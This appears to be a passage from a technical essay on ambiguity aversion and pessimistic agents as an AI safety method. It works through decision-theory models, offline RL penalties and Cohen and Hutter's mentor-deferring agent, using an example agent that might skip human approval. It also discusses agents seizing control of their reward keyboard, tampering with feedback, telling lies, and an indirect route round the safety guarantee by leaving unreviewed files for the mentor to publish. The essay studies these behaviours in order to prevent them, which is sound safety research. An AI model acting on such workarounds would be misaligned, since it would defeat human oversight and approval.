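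No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If the person maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less, choosing red over black means $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means $P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$, so $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$.

The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which is central to the standard theory Leonard Savage published in 1954. The principle holds that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if yellow is drawn. Raising that payment to $100 for both turns them into the other pair of bets, and most people's preference flips.

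Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used the word ambiguity for situations in which a person has too little information to trust one set of probabilities over others. He argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in such situations, and he did not treat their choices as a common mistake. He put bets of this kind to leading theorists and let them reconsider their answers. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, broke them, saw the conflict and kept their choices.

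Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied with an example that adds a coin toss. Option A is to take the red bet on heads and the "black or yellow" bet on tails. Option B is to take the black bet on heads and the "red or yellow" bet on tails. A person with the usual preferences prefers A's bet to B's whichever way the coin lands. But whatever the color of the ball, each option wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a 50 percent chance of $100. Raiffa took this as a reason to revise the original choices. Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem.

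### The max-min rule

Raiffa's argument relies on the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a lottery between $f$ and any third option $h$ to the same lottery between $g$ and $h$. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; published 1989) weakens this axiom to certainty-independence, which applies only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it offers the same prospects whatever the true state of the world.

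The reason for the change is hedging. Black wins if the urn has many black balls and "red or yellow" wins if it has few, so a coin toss between them cancels the ambiguity in both. A constant option cannot cancel anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which holds that if someone is indifferent between two options, a lottery between them is at least as good as either. They then prove that these two axioms, together with the usual ones (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and never ranking an option below another that is no better in any state), hold exactly when the person ranks options by

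$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $C$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless the person is indifferent between everything, their preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

For the urn, let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3. Red scores 1/3 and black scores 0. "Red or yellow" scores 1/3, its value if there are no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" scores 2/3. These scores produce Ellsberg's choices. The set $C$ can be much smaller, as long as it includes some probabilities of black below 1/3 and some above. If black ranges only from 0.30 to 0.37, black scores 0.30 and "red or yellow" scores 0.63, which are still below the 1/3 for red and the 2/3 for "black or yellow". Raiffa's options A and B both score 1/2, so someone who follows the rule treats them as equal and avoids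 the contradiction.

In the approval case, suppose that approval has an expected utility of 0.70, and that skipping has an expected utility somewhere between 0.20 and 0.95, depending on which distribution in $C$ is right. Max-min scores skipping at 0.20, and the agent seeks approval. It would do the same if the top of the range were 50, or if all but one corner of $C$ favored skipping. If new evidence raised the bottom of the range to 0.71, it would skip. (Without full independence, an agent's preferences can also reverse in predictable ways as it learns, a problem that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on worst-case expectations, tries to avoid.)

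*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) argues that $C$ generally mixes the agent's beliefs with its attitude to ambiguity, so it cannot simply be read as the set of probabilities that the agent considers possible. A larger $C$ may mean that the agent knows less, or that it is more cautious about what it knows. The same is true of wider confidence intervals. Earlier, a margin of two typical errors put the bottom of the range for skipping at 0.20. A margin of one would have put it at 0.50 on the same evidence, and the data do not determine which margin to use.

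### Risk aversion is something else

A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100, even when the odds are known. Expected utility theory explains this by the shape of the utility function $u$. If the second $50 adds less utility than the first, the coin toss has less expected utility than the sure $50.

The shape of $u$ cannot explain Ellsberg's choices. Every bet in the table pays either $100 or nothing, so any utility function that increases with money ranks the bets by their probability of winning. Even a very risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would choose to bet on red over black only if it thought red was more likely.

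For the approval agent, risk is the aleatoric uncertainty in individual rewards, and ambiguity is the epistemic uncertainty about skipping. Making the agent risk-averse about rewards therefore gives it a reason to avoid any action whose rewards vary widely, even a familiar one, rather than untested actions in particular.

### Milder rules

Max-min ignores everything except the worst case. Several other rules keep some weight on the rest.

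**Alpha-maxmin** averages the two ends of the range:

$$V(f) = \alpha \min_{P\in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] + (1-\alpha)\max_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

Here $C$ represents how much ambiguity the agent perceives and $\alpha$ how much it dislikes it. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule is max-min, and at $\alpha = 0$ it looks only at the best case. (Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed an early version in 1951, put $\alpha$ on the best case, so the meaning of a high $\alpha$ depends on the author.) Skipping scores

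$$0.20\,\alpha + 0.95\,(1-\alpha) = 0.95 - 0.75\,\alpha,$$

which exceeds 0.70 only if $\alpha$ is below one third. The rule still ignores everything between the two ends.

Ellsberg's 1961 rule takes a weighted average of a best guess and the worst case, where the weight on the best guess, $\rho$, is the agent's confidence in it. If skipping has a best guess of 0.80 and a worst case of 0.20, its score is $0.80\rho + 0.20(1-\rho)$, and the agent skips only if $\rho$ is above five sixths.

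**The smooth model** of Klibanoff and colleagues gives the agent beliefs about which distribution is right. The agent works out the expected utility of an option under each distribution $\pi$, passes it through a function $\varphi$, and averages the results using its probabilities $\mu$:

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(f)]\big)\big].$$

This model separates the agent's attitude to risk, set by the shape of $u$, from its beliefs, given by $\mu$, and its attitude to ambiguity, set by the shape of $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is linear, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, the agent is ambiguity-averse, and as that aversion grows without bound, its decision rule approaches max-min expected utility over the distributions it considers possible.

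Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that skipping is worth 0.95 and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it is worth 0.20. The average is 0.80, so an ambiguity-neutral agent skips. With $\varphi(x) = -e^{-kx}$, where $k$ measures aversion to ambiguity, skipping is as good as a known expected utility of

$$v = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\big(0.2\,e^{-0.20k} + 0.8\,e^{-0.95k}\big).$$

This falls below 0.70 once $k$ exceeds about 1.8.

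To make this separation, Klibanoff and colleagues use preferences over bets on which distribution is correct, in addition to ordinary choices. Such bets are hard to settle in practice. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary options. They give special attention to decision makers who believe that enough data would reveal the true distribution. An offline agent cannot count on getting such data for untested actions.

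**The penalized worst case** comes from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who wanted policies that still work when the policymaker's model is somewhat wrong. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give the general form,

$$V(f) = \min_{p}\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p)\big\}.$$

The agent imagines an adversary that may choose any distribution $p$ but has to pay the agent $c(p)$ for choosing it. If $c$ is zero inside $C$ and infinite outside, this is max-min. In Hansen and Sargent's version the agent has a reference model $q$, and the cost is

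$$c(p) = \theta \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. The parameter $\theta$ is the agent's trust in its reference model. A very large $\theta$ gives ordinary expected utility under $q$, and as $\theta$ approaches zero the agent considers only the worst outcome that $q$ allows.

If $q$ represents the same beliefs about skipping and $\theta = 0.5$, the adversary raises the probability of the bad hypothesis from 0.20 to about 0.53, which lowers the expected utility of skipping to 0.55. The penalty for this change adds 0.13, so skipping scores 0.69 and the agent seeks approval. The smooth model gives exactly the same score at $k = 2$. The two scores match whenever $\varphi$ is exponential, $k = 1/\theta$, and both models apply to the same hypotheses.

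If the adversary may also distort the random variation in individual rewards, the rule penalizes ordinary randomness as well as ambiguity. With normally distributed rewards, a standard deviation of 0.3 and $\theta = 0.5$, it would lower the value of approved work by 0.09. The agent would behave as if it were simply more risk-averse.

The milder rules also behave differently when the agent can skip approval on only some tasks. Under max-min, each skipped approval lowers the agent's worst-case average, so it never skips. Under alpha-maxmin, it skips on either all tasks or none, because approval has the same value under every hypothesis. Under the smooth model or the penalized worst case, a small amount of skipping exposes the agent to little ambiguity and still brings an expected gain of 0.10 per task. With the beliefs above, the best share of tasks on which to skip is $\ln 2/(0.75k)$.

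| $k$ (or $1/\theta$) | Score for always skipping | Best share of tasks to skip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1% |

At $k = 2$ the agent would rather always seek approval than always skip it, but it would rather skip approval on nearly half its tasks than do either. Greater ambiguity aversion shrinks that share but never to zero, as long as the agent's average estimate for skipping is above 0.70. If a single breach can do serious damage, this is a strong reason to prefer max-min or an outright prohibition.

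### How people choose

Ambiguity aversion is common in people but far from universal. In *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015) surveyed a representative sample of about 3,000 Americans. Each could win $15 by drawing a purple ball from either a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls or a box with an unknown mix. Fifty-two percent chose the known box, 38 percent chose the unknown one, and 10 percent were indifferent.

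The pattern reversed when winning was unlikely. When only one of ten colors won, 60 percent chose the unknown box and 19 percent the known one. When nine of the ten won, 58 percent chose the known box. For a hypothetical loss at even odds, 40 percent preferred the unknown box and 34 percent avoided it.

Dimmock and colleagues then varied the odds in the known box until each person was indifferent. On average, people treated the unknown box as equivalent to a known chance of 48 percent in the even case, 24 percent in the one-in-ten case and 71 percent in the nine-in-ten case. Alpha-maxmin fits all three with a single $\alpha$ of 0.56. In the fitted model, the range of probabilities that people consider is 0.40 wide. When one color in ten wins, it runs from 0.06 to 0.46, which extends much further above 0.10 than below it, so even a mildly averse person chooses the unknown box. The data reject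 max-min as a description of the population, but they are noisy, since 42 percent of respondents contradicted an earlier choice at least once.

Laboratory studies find even less aversion. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013) reports that a large majority of subjects were neutral and few were averse. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested 501 people and classed 63 percent as neutral even in the classic case of a 50 percent chance to win. Much of the gap with the American survey comes from how neutral people were counted. The survey counted only people who said they were indifferent, while Kocher and colleagues counted everyone whose choices were consistent with indifference, including some who were slightly averse. The median person was about equally averse in both studies, treating an unknown even chance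 as a known chance of 47 or 48 percent.

The results for unlikely losses matter most for an agent that might cause a rare disaster, but they are the least clear. In the full sample of Kocher and colleagues, 63 percent chose the ambiguous option when it carried a small chance of losing €20. Among the 25 people whom the study did not class as neutral toward ambiguity, only 28 percent did. People who are not neutral seem to dislike ambiguity here, but the evidence comes from a very small group.

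People's attitudes to risk and to ambiguity are only weakly related. Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between them, and Dimmock and colleagues found a small positive one. Dimmock and colleagues also found more ambiguity aversion among people with a college education, which counts against explaining ambiguity aversion as confusion. These findings do not determine how a machine should choose, but they do mean that designers cannot justify max-min as the ordinary human attitude, since most people are much less cautious than max-min.

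### What the machine-learning penalties resemble

Optimizing against the worst plausible model is max-min expected utility, where $C$ is the set of models that fit the records. Taking the lowest value from several Q-functions is a rough version of this, where $C$ is a handful of networks.

The lower confidence bound is also max-min if its penalty reflects a real range of possible averages, which the simple penalty of $1/\sqrt{N}$ does not always do. Under that penalty, skipping scored −0.20 after one trial. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent using that score would prefer a guaranteed reward of zero to an action that cannot earn less than zero. This violates every rule described above, because they all rank an option at least as high as another if it is at least as good in every state. Clipping scores to the possible range, as Jin and colleagues do, removes the problem.

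Variance penalties such as MOPO's are closest to the penalized worst case. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004) list the mean-variance preferences of portfolio theory among its special cases. But a variance penalty cannot match the penalized worst case for every gamble. An agent that subtracts four times the variance from the mean scores a coin toss between 0 and 1 at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it prefers a sure zero even though the coin toss never yields less than zero. MOPO's penalty is even less like a preference about outcomes, because it uses the variance of the next *state*.

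CQL resembles the penalized worst case in form and behavior, but it measures a different distance. Both have a term that grows with the distance between two distributions, and with a penalty strength of 0.01, CQL skipped 12 percent of the time in the earlier example, a compromise that max-min would not allow. Hansen and Sargent measure the distance between models of the world, while CQL measures the distance between the agent's policy and its predecessors' policy. Suppose the agent can send work to either of two reviewers, both known to be worth exactly 0.70, and its predecessors used one of them 98 percent of the time. At the same penalty strength, CQL values always using the other reviewer at 0.21. The agent has no uncertainty about either reviewer, so no attitude to ambiguity could explain why this value is below 0.70.

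## An idealized agent that assumes the worst

Max-min expected utility does not specify where its set of distributions comes from. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) take the set from the agent's own beliefs and prove how the resulting agent behaves. Their agent is idealized, with unlimited computing power, which lets them drop assumptions that offline reinforcement learning usually needs. What happens next may depend on the whole past, the agent may never be in the same state twice, and some mistakes may be permanent. The agent learns as it acts, over a single lifetime, and has a mentor (a person or trusted policy) that can choose an action when the agent defers.

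### How the agent chooses

A world-model is a hypothesis that predicts observations and rewards from the history of actions. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, gives each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy

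$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ is the set of top models, $h_{<t}$ is the history so far, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if model $\nu$ were true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The minimum is the policy's pessimistic value.

Suppose the approval agent has never skipped the approval step, and four models remain:

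| Model | Weight | Value of always seeking approval | Value of always skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: skipping pays more | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B: skipping pays less | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C: the first skip ends all reward | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D: the next request for approval ends all reward | 0.01 | 0 | 0.80 |

At $\beta = 0.85$ the agent considers only model A, and it skips. At 0.95 it also considers B, which lowers the pessimistic value of skipping to 0.50, so it seeks approval. At 0.98 it also considers C, which lowers the value of skipping to zero. At 0.995 it considers all four models, and for every action it could take next, one of them predicts zero reward from then on. More pessimism makes the agent more careful up to a point, beyond which no action is acceptable to it.

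### When the agent defers

The mentor is there for that situation, among others. The agent also keeps a posterior over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and computes three numbers:

- $X$ is the value of acting as that mentor-model would in that world-model.
- $Y$ is the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy.
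- $Z$ is random noise that is always positive, for example a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it acts by itself.

At $\beta = 0.98$, the approval agent has $Y = 0.70$. If the mentor would earn 0.90 under the models the agent draws, it defers whenever $Z$ is below 0.20, which happens 10 percent of the time. If the mentor would earn only 0.70 under those models, it never defers. At $\beta = 0.995$, $Y$ is zero, so the agent always defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that $Y$ is zero only finitely often, assuming that every real reward is above some fixed positive amount.

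When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the action. The agent does not propose one for approval, so it learns only about the actions the mentor happens to take.

### Matching the mentor

Two of the results concern performance. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \big[V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability of deferring also goes to zero.

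The proof uses the fact that if a model keeps a share of a Bayesian agent's belief forever, its predictions must come to match everything the agent later observes. The worst case among the top models therefore approaches the true value of the agent's policy. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep drawing models in which the mentor does better, so it would keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row. It would then see where the mentor's policy leads, the top models would come to predict that correctly too, and the agent could follow the same policy itself. Any advantage the mentor still had would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible. Once the gap has closed, $Z$ is rarely small enough to trigger a deferral.

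The formula compares the two policies from the agent's current situation, so if an early mistake has permanently lowered the reward anyone can earn, the mentor's value is lower too and the guarantee still holds. The results also don't limit how long the agent may take to meet the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter explain that bounds on total lost reward are impossible in fully general environments because of traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot undo.

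### Why the agent probably never sets a precedent

The main safety result is about events. An event $E$ is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "the agent has just skipped approval for the first time". Provided that checking for $E$ is not too expensive to compute, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$P\big[\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}.$$

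As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability, which covers the agent's whole lifetime, also approaches 1. If the event ever happens, the mentor probably chose the action that caused it.

The proof uses a model that Cohen and Hutter call $\mu_E$. It matches the true environment until $E$ happens, and from then on the reward is zero. Model C in the table is an example. The constant $c$ is the ratio of the prior weights, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.

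As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so observations leave the ratio of their weights at $c$. The models the agent leaves out of the top set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the set if it alone weighs more than $1-\beta$.

While $\mu_E$ is in the set, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent follows such a policy. If none does, then $Y = 0$ and the mentor chooses the action. Either way, the agent does not cause $E$.

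The only remaining way to fail is for misleading observations to push the true model's weight so low that $\mu_E$ drops out of the set. Under the true environment, the inverse of that weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever growing by a factor of $k$. For $\mu_E$ to drop out, the weight has to fall by a factor of at least $c\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$, which gives the bound.

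Cohen and Hutter draw two corollaries. First, if designers can compute which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take them either. Second, causing an unprecedented event $E$ is probably useless to the agent as a means to anything else. A plan may earn reward through familiar work before it causes $E$, but under $\mu_E$ it earns nothing afterward, so the pessimistic agent gains nothing by working toward $E$.

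### How much pessimism the bound requires

Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.5, and the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits, $c$ is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. For a failure probability of at most 1 percent,

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 2^{-20} \times 0.5 \;\approx\; 4.8\times 10^{-9}.$$

The agent may ignore only about five billionths of its belief. This fraction is so small mostly because $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of only about 480 billionths. The fraction is about 100 times smaller than that weight to leave a margin in case the true model's weight falls. Even at $\beta = 0.99$, the formula gives a number far below zero, which guarantees nothing.

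Twenty bits is about the information in two or three typed characters. Every additional bit halves the share of belief that the agent may ignore:

| Extra bits to describe the event | Largest $1-\beta$ for a 1% failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 5 in a billion |
| 50 | $4\times10^{-18}$ |
| 100 | $4\times10^{-33}$ |

If "skip approval" is one of about a thousand listed actions, the agent's models can specify it in about 10 bits. Splitting a job into pieces too small to need approval takes more bits to describe, so the agent needs a higher $\beta$ to avoid it.

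The proof fails only if the true model's weight falls too far, so the chance of failure doesn't grow with the number of events the designers are worried about. The same 1 percent chance covers every event that can be described in 20 bits or fewer, including events nobody has thought of, which a blacklist can't cover.

The weight of the true model, $w(\mu)$, also matters, and it may be minuscule at the start because a detailed model of the world has a long description. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and treating the posterior as the new prior. This can raise $w(\mu)$ a great deal, but it cannot raise $c$, because the mentor's experience fits $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ equally well.

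*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) criticizes the 2020 agent on this point, and also for its complexity and lack of finite-time performance bounds. The paper's replacement agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards are always between 0 and 1. The agent hands control to a mentor when its expected value drops too low. The safety condition requires $L$ to be at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event $E$ and $C$ is a fixed constant. The condition no longer depends on the true environment's weight, but the required $L$ still doubles with each additional bit of $K(E)$.

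### Harmless novelty

The proof holds whether or not $E$ is bad. Suppose a new reviewer joins who returns work in half the time. In one model that perfectly fits the agent's experience, using this reviewer even once ends all reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore avoid the new reviewer, just as it avoids skipping approval.

If the mentor uses the new reviewer and a positive reward follows, the weight of that model drops to zero. Slightly longer models remain, such as one in which the *second* use ends all reward, so the mentor may have to set several precedents before the agent uses the reviewer. If the mentor never tries the reviewer, the agent may never try it either. Ebtekar and Cohen note a harder problem, which also affects their own agent, that no mentor can set a precedent for an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has.

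Each time step is new to the agent, and that alone can make it defer. In one model, all reward ends at step 1,000 whatever the agent does. If that model is in the top set at step 1,000, every action scores zero and the agent defers. Ebtekar and Cohen use an encoding in which naming step $n$ takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant. With the $\beta$ from the example, and if the true model's weight stays near 0.5, the set includes models that need up to about 26 extra bits. If we ignore the constant, the mentor would have to choose every action for roughly the first 300,000 steps. After that, the agent would still defer at steps with unusually short descriptions, such as step $2^{30}$.

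A precedent can also remove a protection the designers wanted. If the mentor once skips approval in a hurry and nothing bad follows, that rules out the simplest model that kept the agent from skipping it. The agent may still avoid skipping approval twice, or skipping it on an important job, but those events take more bits to describe, and the guarantee for them is weaker.

### The coin-flip example

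Cohen and Hutter show that the agent remains distinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1. In their example, the two actions are heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor flips a fair coin and so averages 0.75. An outside observer tries to decide whether the actions come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased toward heads.

For every $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half. Otherwise, the agent's value would repeatedly fall below the mentor's 0.75, which the performance theorem rules out. The observer therefore eventually becomes 99 percent sure that the coin is not fair. If the mentor had made every choice, this would happen only with a small probability.

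In this example, the agent can outperform its mentor because heads and tails both have precedents and the agent is free to favor the better one. The example also reveals a gap in the safety theorem. The observer's becoming 99 percent sure is an event, and it is easy to compute. It is certain to happen, yet the theorem says that a very pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Both can be true only if the agent's choices bring the observer close to certainty and one of the mentor's own flips then usually completes the event.

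The theorem therefore covers only the last step. An approval agent could leave unreviewed files in a folder that the mentor routinely publishes, and the mentor would then cause the breach. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a version of this concern about their own agent, whose mentors have to continue from whatever the other policies have done. Cohen (2020), in a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, points to a partial remedy. The theorem could also cover the event "the agent has taken an action that will probably lead to $E$", which the agent causes immediately. But predicting an action's consequences may take more computation than the theorem allows.

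Cohen and Hutter give only an informal argument about how far the agent can outperform a human. They reason that a 99 percent pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern it is more than 99 percent sure of, and that people miss many such patterns. At the level of pessimism in the worked example, the agent would need to be about 99.9999995 percent sure. Cohen concedes in his post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be once it is pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety.

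### Seizing control of the reward

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally for pessimism by considering one workaround. Suppose an agent runs on a computer in Oxford, and a person there types in its rewards. The reward could depend on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. They make different predictions only if someone interferes with the keyboard.

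An agent that maximizes expected reward has a reason to test which hypothesis is right. Suppose it gives each a probability of 1/2, and ordinary good work is worth 0.70 under both. If the agent takes over the keyboard and the keyboard hypothesis is right, it gets the maximum reward from then on, worth 1. If the satisfaction hypothesis is right, the operators are displeased for a while, the agent goes back to work, and the total is worth 0.60. Taking over the keyboard has an expected value of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for ordinary work, so the agent does it. It would do the same if it gave the keyboard hypothesis any probability above 1/4.

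The pessimistic agent compares worst cases, so it keeps working, because ordinary work is worth at least 0.70 and taking over the keyboard could be worth only 0.60. This holds as long as the satisfaction hypothesis is among its top models and the operators would mind the takeover. If the satisfaction hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the keyboard hypothesis, it has about a millionth of the weight, so $1-\beta$ must be below about a millionth. This requirement is still about 200 times less demanding than the one in the worked example, which fits the guess in Cohen's post that this behavior needs much less pessimism than the theorem does.

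Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish a message about that goal from what the message refers to. If people send a reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

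In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen describes how this could lead to catastrophe. To keep its reward at the maximum permanently, the agent would want to secure the physical process that delivers it, and more energy and resources always make that process a little more secure. People would try to stop the agent, so the argument also requires that it has enough ways to act on the world and is capable enough to defeat them. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would try, because its operators would shut it down.

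A common objection is that training may not produce an agent that cares about reward. Reinforcement learning selects policies that earned reward, but the selected policy may pursue a different goal. Cohen replies in the interview that a system is unlikely to become far better than people at maximizing reward without trying to. An agent that can handle unfamiliar tasks also has to work out from its observations what counts as success, and it can tamper with those observations whether or not they are called reward. This reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their goal while they act. An agent whose training leaves it certain that its goal is to win at chess would not need to experiment with the keyboard to find out what its goal is.

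Pessimism addresses the keyboard problem in two ways. First, the agent compares worst cases, which requires the satisfaction hypothesis to be in the top set. Second, by the theorem, the agent probably avoids unprecedented events, and touching the keyboard is one if the mentor has never done it. This second protection applies even if the agent has no idea what satisfies the operators. Cohen and Hutter do not consider the informal argument settled, and they write that people should take the worrying half more seriously than the reassuring half.

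### The assumptions

The results require the true environment to be on the agent's list of models. Cohen and Hutter regard this as harmless if the list contains every computable world, which is still a countable list. But an actual agent runs on a computer inside its environment. An exact model of that environment would have to reproduce the agent's own computation, which runs through every model on the list. No model on the list can require that much computation. The agent could have very good approximations of its world, but the theorem requires an exact model.

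The mentor has to be safe, but only in the sense of not taking dangerous actions. Many proposals for human oversight demand more, because a person has to recognize a dangerous action in time to block it. A person can usually be trusted not to accidentally cause an elaborate catastrophe that they would fail to recognize. It is harder to ensure that the mentor stays safe in situations the agent has created, as the coin-flip example shows.

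Checking for the event must take little enough computation that $\mu_E$ is on the agent's list, and the event's description must be short enough that $\mu_E$ has a reasonable weight. Cohen's post states that designers need only an upper bound on the computational complexity of a bad outcome, and gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". Such a bound ensures that *some* value of $\beta$ is high enough. To know which value, designers also need a lower bound on $c$, and it is hard to say how many bits it would take to specify everyone's death within an AI system's model of the world.

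Computation is another obstacle. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent by looking ahead until discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, it looks 44 steps ahead. Even with only two actions and ten possible responses to each, there are $20^{44}$ possible futures, or about $10^{57}$, and the algorithm evaluates them under every top model. In the doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) writes that the agent most needs efficient estimates of uncertainty, and contributes a faster version of Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives error bars along with its predictions. In the interview, Cohen described getting pessimistic reinforcement learning to work in practice as "tricky".

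### Training an adversary to find the worst case

Cohen's post suggests a shortcut. Instead of listing the top models and checking each one, designers could train an adversary that looks at the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan turn out badly. Cohen works this out in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. The adversary solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(\nu)\le \text{loss}(\nu_{\text{best}})+\delta,$$

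where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the recorded observations and rewards, and may include a penalty for complexity. The slack $\delta$ plays the role of $\beta$. With more slack, the adversary can choose less likely models, and the agent becomes more pessimistic. The agent acts in the real world in an outer loop, which supplies the data. In an inner loop it trains inside the adversary's model, which Cohen calls Adversaryland.

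Cohen uses lying as the main example. Designers can easily provide data in which every lie led to the lowest possible reward. The likeliest explanation may be that only lies people can recognize lead to punishment, and an ordinary agent could then learn to tell subtler ones. But a model in which *all* lies lead to punishment fits the data just as well, and the adversary chooses it because it gives the agent less reward. Inside that model, the agent can try lies that no human has ever encountered and get punished for them. Cohen argues that new actions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for the policy. The same reasoning applies to tampering with feedback, and it would apply to skipping approval if every recorded skip had gone badly.

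A working algorithm of this kind already exists. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train a policy and a model of the environment against each other on recorded data. The model minimizes

$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\hat T} - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\,|\,s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat T$ is the model's probability for the next state and reward. The second term rewards accurate predictions of the records $D$, and the first rewards making the policy do badly. With a small $\lambda$, accuracy dominates wherever there are data. Elsewhere only the first term has any effect, so the model becomes hostile where the agent has no experience. Unlike MOPO, the method needs no estimate of its own uncertainty.

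On twelve datasets of simulated walking and running robots, the method scored a total of 826, against 767 for CQL. Without the adversarial term it scored 694. The hostile model therefore helped overall, but on some datasets the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means no adversary. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset in the real environment and reported the best. When they chose the setting from the training data alone, the total was 786. On six datasets recorded in three simulated mazes, the method scored a total of 67, against 304 for CQL. Rigter and colleagues suggest, following earlier work, that model-based agents may be too aggressive in the mazes and run into the walls, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to keep agents within barriers.

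None of these tests involved an agent with a reason to get around a restriction. Moving from the idealized agent to a trained adversary also loses the most important part of the proof, the arithmetic guarantee that $\mu_E$ is in the top set. The adversary instead has to find a model in which the workaround ends badly, and it searches only in the situations that the agent reaches in simulation. RAMBO's simulations lasted two or five steps from a recorded state, so a workaround that takes twenty unfamiliar steps might never come up in them. If the agent later meets a situation that the simulations did not produce, its policy has to extrapolate, which is the problem that Adversaryland was meant to remove.

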